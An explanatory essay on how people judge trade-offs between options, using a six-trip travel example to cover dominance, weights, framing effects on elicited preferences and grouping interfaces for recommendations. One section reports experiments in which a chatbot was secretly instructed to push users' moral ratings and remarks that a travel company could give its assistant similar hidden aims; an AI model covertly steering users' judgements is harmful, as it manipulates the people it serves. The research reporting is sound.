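# Showing people the trade-offs between conflicting options, and learning their judgements unobtrusively

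## What is a trade-off, and what does a person need to know to judge one?

In most important choices, people compare the possible courses of action, or options, on several criteria, such as price, time or emissions, and usually no option is best on all of them. A trade-off is a gain on one criterion that a person can have only by accepting a loss on another. Several fields study such choices. Decision analysts help officials and companies weigh options, computer scientists working on multi-objective optimisation write algorithms that search for good compromises, and philosophers ask whether some values can be weighed against others at all. Trade-offs also matter to people who design software that proposes or makes choices for others, including assistants built on large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that are trained on text and can converse, explain and call other software.

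A choice is simple when only one criterion matters. *Even Swaps* (Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa, 2020) begins with the example of someone who wants to fly from New York to San Francisco as cheaply as possible and only has to find the lowest fare. The choice becomes harder when that person also cares how long the journey takes.

### Six ways to make one trip

Suppose an assistant must book a trip for a traveller who judges trips on price, hours of travel and kilograms of CO2. The assistant finds six options.

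| Option | Price | Hours | CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €90 | 9 | 20 kg |
| B | €140 | 6 | 30 kg |
| C | €160 | 6.5 | 35 kg |
| D | €210 | 3 | 160 kg |
| E | €120 | 4 | 180 kg |
| F | €100 | 8 | 25 kg |

Less is better in every column, and B costs €20 less than C, takes half an hour less and emits 5 kg less, so C can be ruled out immediately. Analysts say that one option dominates another, as B dominates C, when it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. In symbols, if zᵢ(x) is the figure for option x on criterion i, then x dominates y when zᵢ(x) ≤ zᵢ(y) for every i and zᵢ(x) < zᵢ(y) for at least one i. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) gives the same condition with the inequalities reversed, for criteria on which more is better.

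Official guides sometimes define dominance more narrowly. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for the British public sector, tells analysts to drop an option that is less desirable than some other option across all criteria. If C cost €140, the same as B, that wording would keep C on the list, although nobody who cares about time or emissions would have a reason to choose it. A dominated option also doesn't have to be the worst on any criterion. Another British text, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), illustrates dominance with an option that comes last on every criterion, but C is dominated without being the most expensive, the slowest or the most polluting of the six.

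Without C, five options remain, and none of them dominates another. A is the cheapest and cleanest but also the slowest. F costs and emits slightly more than A but is an hour faster. D is the fastest and most expensive. E is nearly as fast as D and much cheaper, but has the highest emissions. B is in between. These five form the Pareto set, which is what remains once every dominated option is removed. Switching between any two of them makes the trip better in some respect and worse in another. Switching from B to E, for instance, saves the traveller €20 and two hours but adds 150 kg of CO2.

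Arithmetic alone cannot determine which of the five trips is best, because the totals depend on the units. If we add up each row with time in hours and emissions in kilograms, A has the lowest total (90 + 9 + 20 = 119). With time in minutes and emissions in tonnes, A's total is about 630 and E has the lowest, at about 360. The choice of units accidentally sets how much a minute counts against a euro.

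Even removing C depends on two assumptions. The first is that the table lists everything the traveller cares about. In the Government Analysis Function's worked example, which compares sites for a crisis response training centre, two sites are dominated on the listed benefits, but according to the guide it would be premature to drop them because cost is not in the table. Similarly, C might be the only trip without a change of train. The second assumption is that the figures are certain. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to help people choose among an algorithm's solutions, points out that a Pareto set can be incomplete when outcomes vary and people care about individual outcomes more than averages. Suppose B's 6 hours is an average, with five trips in six taking 5 hours and one taking 11, while C always takes 6.5. A traveller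 with an appointment in seven hours would have a good reason to keep C as an option.

### Exchange rates and weights

To choose within the Pareto set, the traveller needs to know her exchange rate, which is how much of one criterion she would give up for one unit of another. The table does not contain this. Decision analysts more often call it a "value trade-off", which Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines as how much a person must gain on one objective to make up for achieving less on another.

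If an hour is worth €15 to her, E's advantages over B are worth €50 (€20 in fare and €30 in time), but E adds 150 kilograms. She should prefer B if avoiding a kilogram is worth more than about 33 cents to her, and E if it is worth less. Two travellers who have the same table and agree on all the facts can therefore rightly book different trips.

A weight does a similar job. It is a number stating how much a given change on one criterion counts against changes on the others. It is easy to overlook that the weight applies to a given change, and people asked for a weight on emissions tend to say how important the climate is. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, written by British officials, rules this out with the example of buying a family car. Safety matters a great deal to the buyer, but if all the cars on the shortlist are about equally safe,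 it should get a low weight because it does little to separate them. The weight should reflect the "swing", which is the distance between the worst and the best option on a criterion, and how much that distance matters to the people deciding.

In the travel example, the swings are €120, 6 hours and 160 kg. Without D and E, emissions range only from 20 to 30 kg across A, B and F. A traveller who cares deeply about the climate should then give emissions a small weight, even though her views have not changed.

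Weights and exchange rates can be converted into each other if value rises in a straight line. If the whole 6-hour swing counts for as much as the whole €120 swing, an hour is worth €20. Often, though, value follows a curve. In a chart from the Government Analysis Function, raising a call centre's capacity from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points of value, while raising it from 180 to 200 adds only about 10. Similarly, the ninth hour on a train may well be worse than the fourth. The rate between two criteria can also change with the level of a third, so the guide recommends listening for stakeholders who answer "it depends". A system with sound weights can compute a score for every option, but getting sound weights is harder than computing the scores.

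### Three ways of being stuck

A traveller who hesitates between B and E may be short of quite different things, and her hesitation looks the same from outside.

She may not know what is attainable. Perhaps she told the assistant that she wanted to pay at most €100, travel for at most five hours and emit at most 50 kg of CO2. Each limit is reasonable on its own, but no option meets all three. Ceyhan calls the combination of the best figures on each criterion the "ideal point", which here is €90, 3 hours and 20 kg. A person who has not seen the options can easily mistake something close to it for a realistic request. She doesn't know that every journey of four hours or less in this list emits at least 160 kg.

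This is easy to put right with only three criteria and six trips. Five options fit in a table, and a reader can see at a glance that A, B and F are slow and clean, while D and E are fast and dirty. Osika and colleagues describe harder cases. With five objectives, the number of solutions can run to hundreds. In one of their examples, Egypt, Sudan and Ethiopia need a schedule of monthly water releases from four reservoirs on the Nile over twenty years. Nobody can say in advance how much irrigation water they would lose by generating a given amount of extra electricity. Osika and colleagues argue that the more complex the problem, the less likely it is that the people deciding can state their preferences beforehand, even roughly, so they need to see the available trade-offs first.

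Or she may know the options perfectly well, including the figure of 150 kg, but not know what that figure is worth to her. According to the abstract of *Even swaps*, trade-offs are difficult because each objective has its own basis of comparison, with precise figures for one and only "high" or "low" for another, and not because there are many trade-offs. Ceyhan, whose examples come from the food-delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, argues that even a manager willing to supply numerical weights cannot easily predict their effect, because scales, units and curved trade-offs all affect which solution comes out. He proposes using an LLM to turn plain requests into settings for an optimiser, but he compared this with older methods using a second LLM as the manager, so the comparison does not show that people find the task easier. The Government Analysis Function reports that direct ratings of how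 strongly people prefer one thing to another are not very repeatable, while their rankings tend to be. If that is right, many people can say that they prefer B to E but would give different answers from week to week about how much they prefer it.

People may not have an exchange rate in mind before they are asked for one. Osika and colleagues cite research suggesting that people often work out their preferences as they choose, and that the context affects the result. If so, a system that asks for an exchange rate may help to create it.

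The remaining possibility is that she knows the options, has thought about her priorities, and believes that two of the values at stake cannot be measured against each other. Philosophers call such values incommensurable, though they use the word in more than one way. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, reserves it for values that lack a common unit and uses "incomparable" where no ranking is possible. The distinction matters in practice because our traveller may be sure that B is better than E while denying that any unit can measure how much better. In that case, she can book B without further help.

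Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, use the word for a more troublesome condition, in which neither option is better and they are not equally good either. The usual argument that this happens relies on small improvements. Joseph Raz's example is a person choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, but the same argument applies to trips. Suppose the traveller finds neither B nor E better. If they were exactly equal, taking €5 off B's price would make B better. So if she still does not find the cheaper B better, the two were not equal.

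Some philosophers answer that one trip is better and she merely lacks the knowledge to see which. Others, including John Broome, hold that "better" is vague in the way "bald" is, so there may be no determinate answer about B and E. Critics have produced many counterexamples to a principle that Broome's own argument relies on, but one can hold that "better" is vague without accepting that principle. Chang accepts that B may be neither better than E, worse than E, nor equally good, but proposes that the two can still be "on a par", which is a fourth relation.

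A traveller who has to book a trip needs to know whether she can still make a justified choice. If a choice is justified only when the option is at least as good as every alternative, she cannot justify choosing either B or E. Amartya Sen's weaker standard, which he calls maximisation, requires only that the chosen option be no worse than any other, so she could choose either. But an assistant following this standard could move her from B at €140 to E at €125, and then from E back to the same B at €145. Neither move is to a worse option, yet she ends up paying €5 more for the trip she started with. Broome replies that in choosing B she has already turned down E at any higher price. She may change her mind later, but only by disowning her first choice. An assistant would therefore need to remember what she had rejected.

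Refusing to name a rate is also different from having a strict priority. A traveller who always puts emissions first, whatever the price, simply takes A. But someone offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month may be indignant at being asked to compare the two. Raz denies that this person is ranking companionship above money, and holds that refusing the comparison is part of what it takes to have such a relationship. People may feel the same about putting a price on climate harm to others. If a program requires a number from them, they will give one they do not believe.

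So the first traveller needs to see the options, and the second needs help working out what she cares about. The third needs the assistant to show her what she would lose with each option and leave the comparison to her.

### Two senses of "non-invasive"

Helping the second traveller requires learning something about her priorities, which researchers often want to do "non-invasively". In medicine, an invasive device enters the body, through an opening or through the skin, so a surgical implant that records brain activity is invasive and electrodes resting on the scalp are not. Interface designers also use "non-invasive" for something that does not disturb what the person is doing.

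An interface can be invasive in one sense but not another. A window that opens during every booking and requires the user to rank twelve criteria is very disruptive to the task, though it involves no contact with the body. A cap of electrodes is medically harmless but may still be a nuisance to someone trying to buy a ticket. From here on, a non-invasive interface means one that gathers a person's judgements while adding little or no work, interruption or bodily intrusion to the task. Travel assistants seldom raise concerns about bodily intrusion, so the main concern is how much they disturb the task.

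### Acceptance and endorsement

The least disturbing assistant would choose without asking and wait for a click. Suppose it offers the traveller option E, showing "€120, 4 hours", and she clicks "OK" between two meetings. She has accepted the choice, which means letting it stand or acting on it. But she has not endorsed it, because endorsing a choice means judging that it was the right one while aware of the relevant trade-offs. She never saw that E emits 180 kg, or that she could have emitted 30 kg for €20 and two hours more.

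If she sees the missing column the next day, she might say that she would have taken E anyway, and from then on she endorses it. She might equally be annoyed. Her click was the same in both cases, so the assistant cannot learn from a record of clicks how she would react.

Which trade-offs are relevant depends on the person choosing, and she may not be able to list them all in advance. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) cite earlier work on people who choose badly because they rely on objectives "that would not be most critical to them upon reflection". A traveller who asked only about price and time may find that she cares about emissions once she sees them, while another may see the same figures and not care. A person can also endorse a choice without thinking that every other option is worse. If she regards B and E as on a par, she can endorse the booking of E and accept that B would have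 been right as well.

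## Does the way a trade-off is shown change the answer people give?

A traveller who has no idea what 150 kg of CO2 is worth to her will probably still answer if an assistant asks. Psychologists and economists disagree about where such answers come from, and so about how far to rely on them.

### Constructed and discovered preferences

In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic says he thinks many preferences don't exist until people are asked for them. When a decision is important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as choosing a job, a house or an operation, people work out their answer on the spot. Both the wording of the question and the way people are asked to reply influence that answer. Lichtenstein and Slovic later edited a book of the same title about the evidence for this view.

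The economist Charles Plott holds a rival view, the discovered preference hypothesis. He argues that people do have stable preferences but need practice, incentives and feedback to find out what they are, so their first answers contain a lot of error.

On both views, a beginner's answers will vary with the format of the question. If Plott is right, the variation should shrink as people choose repeatedly and experience the results, whereas if Slovic is right, it should persist wherever people face questions they have no ready answer to. In that case, researchers can't treat the answers from any format as people's true preferences.

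The early evidence came from a Las Vegas casino, where Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people two bets, each worth 9 chips on average. One gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips, and the other gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79. People chose the two bets about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price they would accept for each bet, about 88% put the higher price on the long shot, and so did 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet.

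Plott and David Grether tried to eliminate this result by designing new experiments to meet thirteen possible objections, but the reversals persisted. According to Slovic, two later teams did eliminate them, in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Plott's view predicts this, although people might also learn from harsh penalties to make their answers agree without learning which answer was right.

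For our traveller, both views could be correct about different columns of the same table. She has sat through the ninth hour of a train journey, so she can learn from experience what an hour is worth. But she can't learn what 150 kg of CO2 is worth from anything that happens to her on the trip.

### Seeing one option or several

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary with $10 to $50 to spend. Dictionary A had 10,000 entries and looked new, while dictionary B had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both would pay $27 on average for B and $19 for A. Students who saw only one would pay more for A, at $24 on average, than for B, at $20.

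Hsee's explanation is that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but everybody can judge a torn cover. People who see only one dictionary therefore rely on the condition of its cover, while people who see two can compare the number of entries. Psychologists call these separate and joint evaluation.

The gap between the two groups that saw a single dictionary could have been due to chance (p = 0.1), but the reversal as a whole was very unlikely to be (p < 0.001). A second experiment, with 112 students, compared a programmer who had good grades but little experience of a particular computer language with one who had poor grades but a lot of experience. The students said they had a much clearer idea of what the grades meant. The candidate with good grades won clearly when students saw only one candidate. This time the weaker result came when students saw both, and the experienced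 candidate won narrowly. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) reviewed many such reversals and explained them in the same way.

People who see one option at a time can even favour one that is clearly worse. In an experiment by Hsee (1998), when each person saw only one set of dinnerware, people judged a set of 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. The larger set was better, because its owner could throw away the broken pieces and still have seven extra intact ones. When people saw the two sets together, they preferred the larger one.

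This matters for the traveller who clicked "OK" on option E without seeing its emissions. If the assistant had added the missing figure and displayed "€120, 4 hours, 180 kg", it would have disclosed everything about E. But she might still not have known whether 180 kg is a lot for such a trip without seeing B's 30 kg next to it.

### Choosing and matching

Even when people see both options, the trade-off they express depends on the kind of answer they have to give. An assistant can ask the traveller to choose between B and E, or to match them, for example by naming the fare at which E would be as good as B. If she had a fixed exchange rate, both questions would reveal the same rate.

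Tversky, Sattath and Slovic tested this in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988) with two road safety programmes for Israel, where about 600 people a year were dying in traffic accidents. Programme X would cut expected deaths to 500 a year for $55 million annually, and programme Y would cut them to 570 for $12 million. X would therefore save 70 more people a year for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 each. When asked to choose, 67% of respondents picked X. Other groups saw the same table with one of the four figures missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have picked X.

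So a ministry that asked people to choose would conclude that most of them valued a life at more than $614,000, whereas one that asked them to match would conclude that almost nobody did.

Tversky and colleagues suggest that people choosing between options tend to go by the most important criterion because this is easy to do and defend. Matching requires some arithmetic, which gives the lesser criterion more influence. In an earlier experiment, Slovic had people match pairs of options, adjusting them until they were equally good, and then choose between them in a later session. The choices should have split evenly, but people tended to pick whichever option was better on the more important criterion.

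The same thing happens with environmental goods. Slovic describes an experiment in which people chose between better air quality and an upgraded computer, and also said how much money each was worth to them. In 41% of cases they chose the better air but put the higher price on the computer. Our traveller might do something similar. If an hour is worth €15 to her, picking B over E implies that avoiding a kilogram of CO2 is worth more than 33 cents. But if she says E would be just as good as B at €130, her answer implies about 27 cents, and an assistant that relied on it would book E at €120.

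Asking for ratings doesn't solve the problem. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* (Fischer and Hawkins, 1993) found that judgements of how strongly people prefer one option behave like choices, money values behave like matches, and ratings on a scale fall in between. Researchers also disagree about the cause. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) confirmed that the form of the answer can change how people rank gambles, but their data contradicted Tversky and colleagues' explanation. They think people combine the information by a different rule for each kind of question. A designer can therefore expect the answers to differ but can't calculate a correction.

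### Splitting a criterion

Splitting a criterion into parts can also change how much weight people give it. Martin Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt showed in 1988 that people gave the parts more weight in total than they gave the undivided criterion.

An extreme case shows how this could change a booking. Suppose the traveller has no strong views and spreads her points evenly over whatever lines the assistant's form contains. If the lines are price, hours and CO2, each gets a third. With the swings in the table (€120, 6 hours and 160 kg), that makes an hour worth €20 and a kilogram worth 75 cents. At these rates, F has the lowest total cost, at about €279, followed by B at about €283.

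Now suppose the form lists the outward and return journeys separately, and each takes half the time. The two journeys together get half the points, while price and CO2 get a quarter each. An hour is now worth €40 and a kilogram of CO2 still 75 cents. F's total rises to about €439 and B's to about €403, so the program books B, even though the trips are the same and the traveller has learned nothing new.

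Most people would adjust their points somewhat when they noticed that two lines concerned the same thing, but Weber and his co-authors found that they do not adjust enough. A company that wanted to make fast trips look better could exploit this without showing any false figures.

### Objecting to the question

Some people do not want to answer at all, like the person in the earlier example who is indignant at being offered money to leave a spouse. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues found similar reactions in experiments on "taboo trade-offs", their term for comparisons between something people hold sacred, such as a life, and something ordinary, such as money. People often get angry with whoever makes such a comparison. In one experiment, participants judged a hospital administrator who had to choose between paying for an operation that would save a child and spending the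 money on the hospital's other needs. They thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he chose to save the child.

Comparisons between two sacred things, such as one child's life and another's, did not provoke the same anger, and people thought better of the administrator for deliberating at length. So it may help to ask about the same trade-off in different terms. A traveller who refuses to say how many euros a kilogram of CO2 is worth might be willing to say that she would rather take B than E. If she refuses that question too, the assistant should record a refusal, because recording a zero or an average would invent an answer.

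### The same question on another day

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeated some questions with the same content on different days, whereas the studies described so far changed the question. They showed people pairs of fictional patients and asked which patient should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain, how long they had waited and how many people depended on them. Participants made sixty decisions per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients in different positions on the screen and their features in a different order. After dropouts, the researchers analysed answers from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

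Where nearly everyone agreed on the right patient, people repeated their own answer about 99% of the time. On the three controversial pairs in the second study, 12% to 14% of answers differed from the choice that person usually made, out of a possible maximum of 50%. Only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

People seem to have switched answers because some pairs were close calls. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature and used the weights to score every patient. The closer the two patients' scores, the more often the person switched. Carelessness seems a less likely reason, because on the controversial pairs people took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones. In the second study they also had to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time.

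They also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. In the second study, models of the same person from sessions on different days agreed on 80% of pairs on average, only slightly more than the 73% for models of different people. Models of a simulated person who followed a fixed rule agreed on only 89%, so some of the disagreement comes from the modelling.

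Someone who is indifferent between two patients can switch between them without being confused, just as the traveller can pick either B or E if she regards them as on a par. The participants also had nothing at stake and, because the patients were fictional, never found out how a transplant had gone. They had the practice that Plott's hypothesis requires but not the feedback, so the result is not strong evidence against it.

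Close calls create a difficulty for software that learns people's weights. The software learns little about the traveller's exchange rate from her choice between two very unequal trips. It learns much more from a close call, but that is also where she is most likely to answer differently next week. *Active learning* methods choose each new question based on earlier answers. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) recommends that anyone who uses them on moral questions first consider how much people's answers are likely to vary.

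### When the assistant has a manner or an aim

A conversational assistant adds its own words and manner to the display. *Anger Speaks Louder?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) varied only the manner. The 147 people who completed this online study made decisions in four moral dilemmas, such as whether to pay a ransom that would finance further violence, and rated their certainty. An assistant then argued against each decision, and the participant decided again. Everyone who made the same choice read the same text, but some saw it in a speech bubble with an animation expressing anger or sadness.

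On a scale from −3 to 3, people's certainty shifted towards the opposite decision by an average of 0.34 points with plain bubbles, 0.45 with sad ones and 0.81 with angry ones. Only the angry bubbles differed reliably from the plain ones. The effect was modest. The reported test implies that the type of bubble explains about 6% of the variation in these shifts that other factors don't explain (a partial eta squared of 0.06). Most people also kept their original decision, and between 9% and 18% changed it, depending on the dilemma. Men reported more influence from the angry assistant than women did, although according to Zhang and colleagues the anger shifted both about equally, so users' own reports are a poor measure of how much a display influenced them.

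In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated eight minor wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the same act again. In four rounds, the chatbot discussed the act, and the researchers had secretly instructed it to push ratings above 5 down and ratings below 5 up. In the other four, a second chatbot talked about harmless subjects, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets.

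Forty-seven people also gave ratings about two weeks later. Among them, the ratings that the chatbot tried to lower fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation, and to 6.81 at the follow-up. Only 26 people had ratings that it tried to raise, and these rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. The control ratings hardly changed.

Teng and colleagues report effect sizes (Cohen's d, a change divided by a measure of spread) of 0.83 for the immediate fall and 1.58 for the immediate rise. For the rise after two weeks, they give 2.27 in the text and 2.07 in the abstract. The averages suggest smaller effects. Dividing the immediate changes by the ordinary spread of ratings between people gives about 0.6 for the fall and 0.95 for the rise, which is still a lot for five minutes.

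The evidence that the changes last is weaker. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and people who give an unusually extreme rating once tend to give a milder one next time anyway. To check for this, the researchers divided the control ratings into high and low ones. Neither group changed significantly over five minutes, so this tendency does not seem to explain the immediate effect. But by the follow-up, the high control ratings had also fallen, without any persuasion. The control conversations also never discussed the act being rated, so some of the effect may come from thinking about it for five minutes. The researchers conclude that people did not notice the persuasion, but their evidence is only indirect: people found both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing.

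Both experiments used assistants that tried to change people's minds or at least argued against them, and an assistant that only lists trips may have much less influence. Still, a travel company could easily give its assistant similar instructions, and the customer would see only a friendly conversation.

### What a designer can do

Every display has some influence, but a designer can at least measure it and reduce the parts that are easy to reduce. Showing options together is a good start, because figures such as 180 kg mean little alone. However, people often compare options side by side and then experience only the one they choose, so they can mispredict how they will feel about it (Hsee and Zhang, 2004, *Distinction Bias*). The half-hour difference between B and C stands out when they are shown together, but the traveller might not notice it on the train. The assistant could therefore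 show the options together first, then show her favourite alone with a short description of the day she would have.

An assistant can also vary the format of its questions. After seeing her pick B over E, it could later ask what fare would make E as good as B. If both answers favour B, it can book B with some confidence. If they disagree, as 33 and 27 cents do, it has learned that her exchange rate is uncertain in the range that decides between B and E. It can also recalculate its recommendation without asking her anything, once with time as a single criterion and once with it split up. Asking her to explain her choice is a weaker check, because people sometimes defend choices they did not make.

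Boerstler and colleagues advise repeating questions when the stakes are high and the answers are likely to be close, as in kidney allocation. They think asking once can be enough when preferences are clear or when 80% to 90% stability is acceptable. Planning a trip usually falls into the second group, and a traveller asked the same question every Monday would soon stop using the assistant. But the assistant can compare the trips she books over several months without asking her extra questions.

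Finally, the designer can report how much an answer depends on the display. For one traveller, this means telling her that her choice suggests she prefers B but the fare she named suggests she prefers E, and letting her decide. For a ministry or a hospital, it means publishing the result for each format and how often people changed their minds. In one of the kidney cases, 52.9% of all answers favoured the first patient, but about 14% of answers differed from the same person's usual answer. Reporting only the first figure would make this narrow majority seem more settled than it was.

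## How can a long list of options be grouped so that a person can grasp it?

Seeing trips side by side helps the traveller only when there are few of them. Even after a program has removed the dominated options, nobody can take in the sixty laptops or several hundred reservoir schedules that may remain. Designers therefore sort them into a few groups and tell the person what she would gain and lose by moving to each.

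### Grouping the trips by hand

With the six trips, the assistant first removes C, which B dominates. It then picks a reference option, say B, and marks each remaining trip as better or worse than B on each criterion. It groups trips with the same marks and names each group after what its trips gain and lose relative to B.

| Group | Trips | Compared with B |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper and cleaner, but slower | A, F | Saves €40–50 and 5–10 kg, adds 2–3 hours |
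| Cheaper and faster, but dirtier | E | Saves €20 and 2 hours, adds 150 kg |
| Faster, but dearer and dirtier | D | Saves 3 hours, adds €70 and 130 kg |

The traveller can now read three short phrases instead of twelve figures. If the assistant had also made a group called "cheaper", containing A, E and F, it could drop that group as redundant, because the lower price already appears in the table's titles, along with what she would give up for it.

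The groups depend heavily on which option is used as the reference. Compared with F, trip A is cheaper and cleaner but slower, while B, D and E are all faster but more expensive and more polluting. Those three therefore fall into one group, even though B emits only 5 kg more than F and E emits 155 kg more, because the marks show the direction of each difference but not its size. An assistant could treat small differences as "about the same", but someone would then have to decide how many kilograms count as small, and that depends on what a kilogram is worth to the traveller.

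### The organization interface

Pu and Chen, in *Trust Building with Explanation Interfaces* (2006), automated this procedure for online shops, where a product can have eight or more criteria. Their "organization interface" shows one recommended product, the top candidate, above several groups with titles such as "these notebooks have a lower price and faster processor speed, but heavier weight". After trying out more than 13 paper prototypes on users, they settled on five principles:

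1. Group the other products by how they trade off against the top candidate.
2. Write the titles in conversational language and mention few criteria. Pu and Chen set the ceiling at four, but many users said they could not handle more than three, and the algorithm stops at three.
3. Remove dominated groups and make the rest differ from each other in both titles and contents. In a pilot study, fewer than four groups worked best, although the later experiment used four.
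4. Show actual products under each title, up to six per group. Users found what they wanted much faster this way than with titles alone.
5. Within a group, put the products with the greatest net gain over the top candidate first. Users found their choice more quickly than when the interface sorted products by similarity to their request.

The algorithm first marks each product as better or worse than the top candidate on every criterion. It then finds recurring combinations of marks using Apriori, a method shops use to find goods that customers often buy together. Apriori counts single marks, discards the rare ones, joins the rest into pairs, discards the rare pairs, and goes on to sets of three. This saves a lot of counting, because a combination can't be more common than any of its parts. Each remaining combination is a possible title, and one product can fall under several. If a single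 trip is enough to support a title, our four trips produce 17 titles, including "cheaper" (A, E and F) and "faster, but dirtier" (D and E).

Next, the algorithm removes dominated titles. It removes a title if a longer one contains all its marks, which leaves only the three titles in the table. It also removes a title if another one covers the same criteria, is at least as good on all of them and is better on at least one. This removes D's group, because "faster, but dearer and dirtier" is worse on price than "cheaper and faster, but dirtier" and otherwise matches it. D therefore disappears from the screen, even though it is in the Pareto set and is an hour faster and 20 kg cleaner than E.

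The result changes if Apriori keeps only titles that at least two trips share. Two groups then remain, "cheaper and cleaner, but slower" (A and F) and "faster, but dirtier" (D and E), and every trip has a place. So a technical setting that the traveller never sees can determine whether she finds the fastest trip.

To choose which groups to show, the algorithm scores each product by its net gain over the top candidate:

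net gain = Σ wᵢ × (improvement on criterion i ÷ range of criterion i)

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and a loss counts as a negative improvement. Pu and Chen call this score the "exchange rate", although it is not a rate at which anyone would swap one criterion for another. With equal weights of one third and the swings of €120, 6 hours and 160 kg, the scores against B are 0.010 for F, −0.007 for A, −0.146 for E and −0.299 for D. A group's score is the average of its members' scores, so the group with A and F comes first, with F listed above A.

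For each later place, the algorithm multiplies a group's score by its diversity, which is high if the group shares few marks and few products with those already chosen. This works only for positive scores, because multiplying a negative score by a larger diversity makes it more negative and so penalises a group for being different. Scores will be negative whenever the top candidate is already the best option by the person's own weights, since every alternative is then a net loss.

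*Experiments on the Preference-Based Organization Interface in Recommender Systems* (Chen and Pu, 2010) describes a later version without this problem. It asks for the person's preferences and weights, and makes the best match the top candidate. It scores a title by adding up the weights of the criteria mentioned, each multiplied by 0.75 for an improvement or 0.25 for a loss, and then multiplying the sum by the average quality of the products under that title. All scores are now positive, and the diversity step works as intended. A shopper can also click on a title to ask for more products of that kind, which is a form of critiquing.

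A laptop has more criteria than fit in a title, so the same group of laptops can often go under several titles. If the weights are equal, the new formula gives a title listing three improvements a higher score than one listing two improvements and a loss. Someone who reads only the titles may then accept a laptop without learning what she gives up for it.

### Experiments with shoppers

In spring 2005, Pu and Chen asked 72 volunteers to use one display to choose a digital camera and another to choose a notebook computer. They varied the order of the displays and which product each display showed. Both displays contained 25 products, with the most popular one at the top. The ranked list gave each of the other products a "why" note comparing it with the most popular one. The organization interface instead sorted the other products into four groups. Afterwards, participants rated each display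 on scales from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Groups | Ranked list |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived competence of the interface | 3.31 | 2.75 |
| Intention to use it again | 3.27 | 2.67 |
| Perceived effort | 2.54 | 3.10 |
| Average time to choose | 2.62 minutes | 2.60 minutes |

The differences in the ratings are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001 for each). People felt that the groups saved them effort, but they took practically the same time with both displays.

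Pu and Chen interpret the ratings as evidence of trust, but their competence score combined only two statements, one about feeling comfortable with the interface and one about comparing products efficiently. They did not measure whether people chose products that suited them better. The displays also differed in more than grouping. As Chen and Pu point out in their later paper, users of the list had to read the notes one by one, while the group titles were already visible. Some of the advantage may come from these titles, and a list with a short comparison printed beside each product might have done nearly as well.

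The 2010 experiment measured effort more closely. Forty-four people, mostly students, chose a tablet computer or a camera. Half used the preference-based groups, and half used an older method that suggests combinations of changes, such as "lower processor speed and cheaper", without considering the user's priorities. Everyone could also write their own requests. People who used the groups took an average of 4.07 minutes, compared with 5.98 for the older method, and visited 6.23 pages, compared with 10.59. They also saw more products, 53.5 compared with 22.3, counting repeats. But they were no more confident that they had found the best one, with average ratings of 3.82 and 3.86.

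Nobody in this experiment used a ranked list, so these savings don't show that groups work better than a ranked list. The older interface also required an extra click to see any products under a suggestion, which probably explains part of the difference in page visits.

Chen (2020), in *User-Centric Design and Evaluation of Explanation for Recommendation*, summarises further comparisons between grouped options and lists. In a study of 120 people, participants from both Western and East Asian backgrounds preferred the grouped options, and the preference was stronger among the Chinese participants. In an eye-tracking study, half of those who saw a list chose a product, compared with 71% and 100% for two grouped layouts. However, the study split only 21 people across the three displays, so a few undecided participants could account for the difference.

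### Clustering large Pareto sets

Marking options against a reference suits a shop that has one sensible product to recommend. A Pareto set with hundreds of options may have no obvious reference. Analysts often cluster such a set instead, grouping options with similar figures.

One common method is k-medoids. The analyst chooses a number of clusters, k, and the program picks k of the options as provisional representatives, or medoids. It assigns every other option to the nearest medoid, then tries replacing medoids with other options and keeps any change that reduces the total distance. If we scale each criterion by its swing and ask for two clusters of our five trips, the slow, clean trips A, B and F form one cluster, and D and E form the other. F represents the first cluster because it lies closest to A and B.

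A medoid is always a real option. The better-known k-means method represents a cluster by its average, which for D and E would be a trip that nobody sells, costing €165, taking three and a half hours and emitting 170 kg.

To check whether the clusters make sense, analysts can use the silhouette index. For each option, they calculate the average distance to the rest of its own cluster (a) and to the nearest other cluster (b), then divide b − a by the larger of a and b. A score near 1 means the option fits its cluster well, and a score below 0 means it would fit better in another. F scores 0.75, but B scores only 0.47 because it lies partway towards the fast trips.

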